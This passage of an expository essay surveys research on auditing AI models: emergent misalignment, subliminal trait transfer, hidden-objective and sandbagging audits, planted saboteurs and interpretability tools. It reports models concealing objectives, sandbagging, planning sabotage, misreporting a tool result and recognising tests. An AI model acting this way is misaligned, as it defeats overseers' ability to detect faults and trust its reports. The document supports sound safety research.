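Knowing the stages of training can also show a developer where to look. In an informal report, Google DeepMind's interpretability team finds that most safety-relevant properties of the company's Gemini models seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, seem to matter less. The researchers don't extend this finding to other companies' models. The result surprised them, even though their own company wrote the recipe. They discovered it by training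 a model without the later stages and testing it.

### Misconduct learned from insecure code

The best-known failure of prediction comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were malicious or otherwise misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

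*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls from that study. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The effect therefore depended on the context of the flawed code as well as on the flaws.

Anyone who read the dataset could have predicted that the model would write insecure code, but not its other misconduct. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice, which would be harder for a reviewer to notice, caused slightly more misconduct than absurdly wrong advice.

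To explain the effect, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and added each one's direction to the activations to see how the answers changed. The feature that most affected misconduct is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

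The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss by making the flawed answers in the new data more probable, but this character also behaves badly in other situations. The explanation is short, and it connects the training data to the misconduct through something they measured inside the model.

The feature also gave warning of misconduct before Wang and colleagues' behavioural test detected it. When they mixed good and bad examples, the feature's activity rose substantially with only 5% bad examples, while the test score was still zero. The test detected misconduct once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The misconduct was easy to reverse. After further training on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of answers counted as misaligned, and after training on a similar amount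 of correct health advice, 0.5% did.

This is one of the best results for sparse autoencoders, which failed on other practical tasks described earlier. But Wang and colleagues say the audit was relatively straightforward because they already knew about the misconduct, had questions that brought it out, and could compare the model with a slightly earlier version. An auditor looking for an unknown fault may have none of these advantages.

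Later work has made the spread of misconduct more predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activations on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning and could predict from them how aligned its answers would be afterwards. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misconduct spreads further from tasks the original model had learned well. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) asks whether the spread would surprise someone who knew which situations the original model represents as similar.

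If these results hold up, developers will be able to predict some effects of a dataset before training on it. To do so, they will need to measure the model they are about to fine-tune, because the data and training method alone don't show which situations the model treats as alike.

### Traits passed on through numbers

In the insecure-code experiment, a careful reader could see that something was wrong with the data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed that clue in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same original model, on the numbers alone. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% afterwards.

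According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), subliminal learning appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in smaller public models. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment can also pass from a teacher model to its student this way. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes related methods, including one that transfers a bias by selecting examples from an existing dataset, so the teacher doesn't have to write any data.

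In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the transfer usually failed when teacher and student started from different original models. The same file of numbers may therefore change one model but not another. To judge whether the file is safe, an inspector would have to know which model wrote it and which model will learn from it.

Researchers disagree about what causes the transfer. *Subliminal Steering* surveys the explanations. One is that the transfer comes from the few positions in a sequence where teachers with different biases would choose different numbers. Another is that the teacher's instruction acts like a single direction in its activations, and that fine-tuning builds this direction into the student.

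The role of the learning rule is also in dispute. One team reported that transfer requires an adaptive method such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, but another achieved it with plain gradient descent. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes transfer to LoRA, a method that trains a small adapter instead of all the weights. Another study found that transfer occurs with adapters of every size when the learning rate and the amount of data are suitable. These researchers know the objective, the learning rule and every training example, but they disagree about which of them matters for transfer.

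Hadley and Gultepe (2026) warn in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that an ordinary audit of the training data would miss the hidden signal. This problem is growing as developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. They offer a possible remedy. When they created a bias by adding a direction to the teacher's activations, the slopes that the resulting data produced in training were correlated with that direction. A similar check could reveal a signal that readers can't see, but it requires a model's weights as well as the data.

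### When the run differs from the plan

A judgement based on the recipe also assumes that the training program did what its designers intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which it didn't. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), this raised the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them from 11.2% to 36.4% in a small run that wasn't part of any released model. Someone who had read only the plan would have thought that the penalty didn't affect the written reasoning.

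Anthropic has made a similar mistake more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the mistake affected about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. An auditor therefore needs records of what the program did as well as a description of the recipe.

### A model with a hidden objective

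Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether auditors could discover what a model had learned when only its developers knew. They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue high scores from *reward models*, the networks that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the two stages of this training. The model first learned from synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as preferring recipes that include chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. It then learned to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why it did so.

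Leaving some biases out was a way to test whether the model had learned a general objective or only a collection of habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with the public model Llama 3.3 70B. The model also began to exploit the biases they had left out when they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, but not when they trained it on the better answers alone. The training method apparently determined whether the objective became general, as people who favour the recipe would expect. But the researchers found this out by training both versions and comparing their behaviour.

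In the original experiment, four teams tried to find the objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that had the model's weights and a sample of its training data all succeeded. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

The model's behaviour revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not what connected them. Unusual prompts sometimes got the model to disclose what it was concealing. Sheshadri and colleagues report that when Marks's team had the model write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about reward-model biases. The rate rose to 11.4% when the model continued a text about "the assistant" in the third person. Both methods almost always failed on the replica.

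The training data contained documents that described the biases outright, so an auditor could find those documents by searching for the right phrase. Auditors with the weights could also inspect the model's features, which could suggest what phrase to search for. But every successful team had both the weights and the data, so the experiment can't show whether either would have been enough alone.

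Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times under different conditions. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and that combining many agents' findings raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data and inspecting the model's features were both key to success.

The features were useful partly because of the data they were learned from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the synthetic documents, but failed with one that wasn't. The successful autoencoder may have served mainly as a complicated way to search that data.

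Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a *natural language autoencoder* to find out whether the weights were enough without the data. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of activations into a description of fewer than 500 tokens, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and after training the descriptions account for 60–80% of the variation in the activations. At 17 bits per token, each description takes at most 8,500 bits. As with sparse features, the description is short only for someone who already has the very large networks that write and decode it.

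Agents with this tool could identify the hidden objective without access to the training data. The descriptions sometimes mentioned reward-model biases, or even the invented Oxford study, although the autoencoder's training text didn't include the documents. The autoencoder had started as a copy of the audited model, so this knowledge must have come from the weights. When the researchers applied the same method to a later layer, the descriptions didn't mention reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give explicit credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the earlier rules had undervalued it.

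The agents sometimes did worse when they could search more of the training data. Those that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the synthetic documents that caused the misconduct, did better than those that could search the data from every stage. Agents with all the data mostly searched the later stages, where they expected to find the cause.

### Audits of other planted faults

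One model is a small basis for conclusions about auditing, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

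The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used another model to write varied opening texts for the audited model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that examined activations helped on some models but never matched the best tools that used only prompts and answers. For example, a sparse autoencoder raised detection of a bias against regulating AI from one attempt in 16 to eight, while two prompting tools reached 15.

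How the researchers trained a model strongly affected how easily the agent could audit it. Average success across the tools was 51.3% for models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then received the weaker training in concealment, but 22.2% for models that learned from examples of the behaviour and received the stronger training. On this second group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Knowing the recipe would help an auditor choose a tool and recognise when a failure to find anything is weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

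An audit at the UK AI Security Institute was harder because the team that made the models tried to mislead the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied *sandbagging*, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test. Two of the five models sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives.

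After 160 hours of work with prompts, transcripts and probes of the activations, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly judged all three harmless ones to be sandbagging. The probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models, but the odd habits also triggered them. In a second phase, the auditors could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless ones as well. Even with this method, the auditors classified only two of the five correctly.

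Auditors do better when a model doesn't hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and gave them to an auditor along with two harmless models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, and a human auditor used them to identify all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it combined thousands of them.

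The researchers also found that one of the saboteurs, given the words "The next time I'm deployed", continued with a plan to insert security flaws. They had removed the sabotage instructions from its training examples, so they suggest it may have learned this goal subliminally.

In all these experiments, somebody planted the fault deliberately and knew what counted as finding it. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that faults developing gradually over a long training run may leave more diffuse traces inside a model, which would make them harder to find.

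### Doubts about internal evidence

Some critics think examining a model's internals will contribute little to safety. In their AI Frontiers commentary, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that despite years of effort, mechanistic interpretability has failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave. They were responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri and colleagues, supports the critics, since auditors who get better results from prompts have less reason to spend time on activations.

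Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and helped to found the field, now has more modest aims. Introducing an interview with him on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead", because he sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. In the interview, Nanda calls himself a convert to probes, which he describes as simple and boring but effective. He wants several different methods, each of which adds some confidence that a system is safe. His view is a reason to keep collecting evidence from inside models, but not to wait for a complete explanation.

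Other researchers think this change of aim gives up too much. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability has to compete on practical scores with methods that need fewer resources, only research that scores well will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. This is a good argument for funding the research, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide this year whether to release a model.

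*The pragmatic interpretability trap* also criticises natural language autoencoders because their descriptions can include thoughts that the model doesn't have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions often make false claims about the text the model is reading. Claims are more reliable when they concern the text's general theme rather than specific details, and when they recur over several tokens. The researchers therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other methods.

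In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this account by showing that the model attended more strongly to its own answer than to the tool's. The descriptions did mention deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result, so the researchers think it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive the user.

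The critics are right that nobody can certify a large model by explaining all of its weights. Their case is weaker against narrower uses of interpretability, because an auditor can use evidence from a model's internals without a complete account of the model. The toxic persona feature gave a warning before the behavioural test did, and the natural language autoencoder helped agents find a hidden objective without the training data.

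### Who can see the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording could cite published papers on the training of AlexNet and AlphaGo. People outside today's leading companies seldom have as much information about how a model was trained. *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* describes an attempt to follow up Anthropic's finding that models which learn to cheat on coding tasks can become broadly misaligned. The researchers had neither Claude's weights nor the details of its later training, so they built their own version of the experiment. They couldn't tell beforehand whether the result would hold for any other model.

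A few outside evaluators have recently gained more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. An evaluator inside a company may be able to compare a training run with its plan, but only if the agreed access covers the relevant records.

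Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). California requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Those documents can describe a company's precautions without revealing what data a particular model was trained on. Most people outside the companies can therefore judge a model by its recipe only if they trust the developer's description of that recipe.

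### What each kind of evidence can establish

Training records can show where a known fault came from and how to remove it. Complete records can also confirm that a particular dataset or penalty was not used in a run. They are much weaker evidence that a fault is absent. A harmful trait may come from data that look harmless, or from documents that nobody thinks to check. Even someone who has read all the data has to predict how the model will generalise from them, and models trained with the same recipe and data but different seeds can generalise differently.

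Behavioural tests measure what the finished model does, whatever its developers intended. They can also put an upper bound on how often it fails. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate on cases of the same kind is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 2,100 tests the bound is about 0.14%, or up to about 1,400 failures in a million requests. The calculation doesn't apply to kinds of request that the tests left out, or to a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

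Models may often recognize that they are being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their autoencoder to Claude Opus 4.6 during 16 sets of tests. In ten of them, the descriptions of more than 5% of transcripts suggested that the model was representing its situation as a test. In seven of those ten, the model never said so. More realistic tests should help. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports that giving an auditing agent real instructions, tools and code raised the average realism score of its tests from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated didn't change significantly, so poor realism doesn't always distort the result.

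Internal evidence can reveal something the model's answers don't show, and can suggest what to look for in the data. A finding is convincing if changing the feature changes the behaviour as predicted, as it did with the toxic persona feature. Finding nothing is much less informative, because the auditors may have examined the wrong layer or their tool may lack a feature for the fault. A probe can also raise a false alarm, as Taylor and colleagues' auditors discovered. Only a proof could rule out a fault on every possible input, but the accuracy proofs described earlier are useful only for very small networks.
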